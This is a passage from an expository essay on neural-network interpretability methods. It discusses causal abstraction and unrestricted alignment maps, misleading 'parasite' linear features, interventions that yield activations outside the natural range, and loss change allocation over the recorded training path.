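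Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input. For each possible output, every layer must also have some state that leads to it, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild, though the one about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies.

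Unlimited maps are too powerful because they can, in effect, carry out the algorithm themselves. After a swap, the list contains variables from two different inputs, and usually no single input would produce that combination. The map can therefore translate it into any activations, including ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

The experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about location disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

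Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences with the right name, and compared the models with an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Only the two larger Pythia models, of 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, the linear maps' score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours the linear maps, but say they cannot give a formal reason why.

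*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and concludes that, in a minimal sense, a network does implement all these algorithms. On this view, most of them lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. A map that works only on the examples used to fit it gives no such prediction. The experiments on names provide some support for this reply, since the flexible map's score was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences.

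This reply restores much of the factual content that the theorem seemed to remove. Two maps that make different predictions about new inputs are not equally good descriptions, so the choice between them is not a matter of convention. But success on new inputs is not sufficient, even for linear maps.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, asked whether a linear map could make a model appear to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which no competent English model should do. Suppose one direction in the activations, g, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and another, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for both. We can describe the same activations using g + n and n − g instead. For "the man", these are −1.5 and 0.5. For "the woman", g + n is 0.5. If we give g + n that value for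 "the man" and leave n − g unchanged, both are 0.5, so g is 0 and n is 0.5. Because n is now positive, the verb becomes plural, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

In Pythia-1B, a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced this effect strongly on sentences outside its training data. The same kind of map identified a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the variable's value changed sums by ten, as expected from the carrying algorithm, so that 27 + 64 could become 81 instead of 91. But removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model could evidently add without them, although other components may have compensated.

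Here an extra experiment showed that a description was false even though it had passed the usual test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in causal abstraction generally, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network a variable is represented. Researchers may need to test separately whether the network normally uses the part they have found.

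### States that never occur in use

Researchers can set activations to any value, but some of the resulting states never occur when the network runs normally. Suppose that natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce activations that diverge from natural ones.

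Some departures from normal activations are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a departure is misleading. The network adds the activations of three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Inputs from class A activate the first unit or the second, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to either of two class B inputs changes the answer to A, which seems to confirm that the researcher has found how the network tells the classes apart. But for one of those inputs, the answer changes only because the third unit switches on, and no natural input activates that unit.

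An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another. Testing every context is not feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range. They also trained alignment maps to keep the activations closer to that range. In a synthetic test, the average departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and the maps worked better on classes outside their training data.

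Distance from the natural range is only a rough warning. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, harmless departures raise it as well as harmful ones, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Biologists have a milder version of this problem, since keeping female water striders on a patch might change how the males compete. With networks, the problem weakens the advantage of being able to run any experiment. Two accounts of a network may differ only about states that never occur in use. An experiment can distinguish them, so the choice between them is not a matter of convention, but the result may be of little interest to someone who wants to explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

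### The path taken in training

The straight line that integrated gradients follows is the researcher's choice, because the network does not pass through the inputs on that line when it processes a prompt. But during training, the parameters do move from their starting values to their final ones, in a series of steps that a program can record.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used this record to divide the change in a network's loss, its error on the training data, among the parameters. Their method, *loss change allocation*, starts from the equation

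L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

where L is the loss, and θ₀ and θ_T are the parameters before and after training. At each small step, a parameter's share is the distance it moved multiplied by the slope of the loss in its direction. The shares then add up over the whole of training. A negative share means that the parameter helped to reduce the loss.

As in the wage example, every path gives the same total, but the shares can depend on the path. No fact about the two groups of workers favoured one path, but for a network's parameters we can use the path recorded during training. Evolving populations have histories too, but biologists seldom have a complete record of one.

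In a ResNet image classifier, only 50.7% of the parameters reduced the loss in an average step, and the first and last layers increased it over the whole of training. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. So even when the path is the one training actually took, we can't infer from a layer's share of the change in loss what would have happened if that layer had not changed.

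The record also leaves some choices open. Training moves the parameters in jumps, and Lan and colleagues join successive positions with straight lines. The loss can curve considerably even within these small jumps. When they used only the slope at the start of each jump, they overestimated ResNet's total fall in loss by about 1,190%. Measuring the slope at several points along each line reduced the error to 0.03%. Some of that curvature may come from interactions between parameters, in which case a bent path between the same two positions would divide the fall in loss among the parameters differently.

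The coordinates are also a choice. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) adapts the method so it can credit any set of perpendicular directions instead of individual parameters. Suppose two parameters each rise by 1, and the loss falls by 1 because of the second alone. Loss change allocation gives all the credit to the second parameter. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, all the credit goes to the direction in which both parameters rise together, although the path is the same.

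Finally, a parameter's history is not the same as its role in the trained network. Loss change allocation assigns no credit to a parameter that happened to start at a useful value and never moved, even if the network would fail without it.
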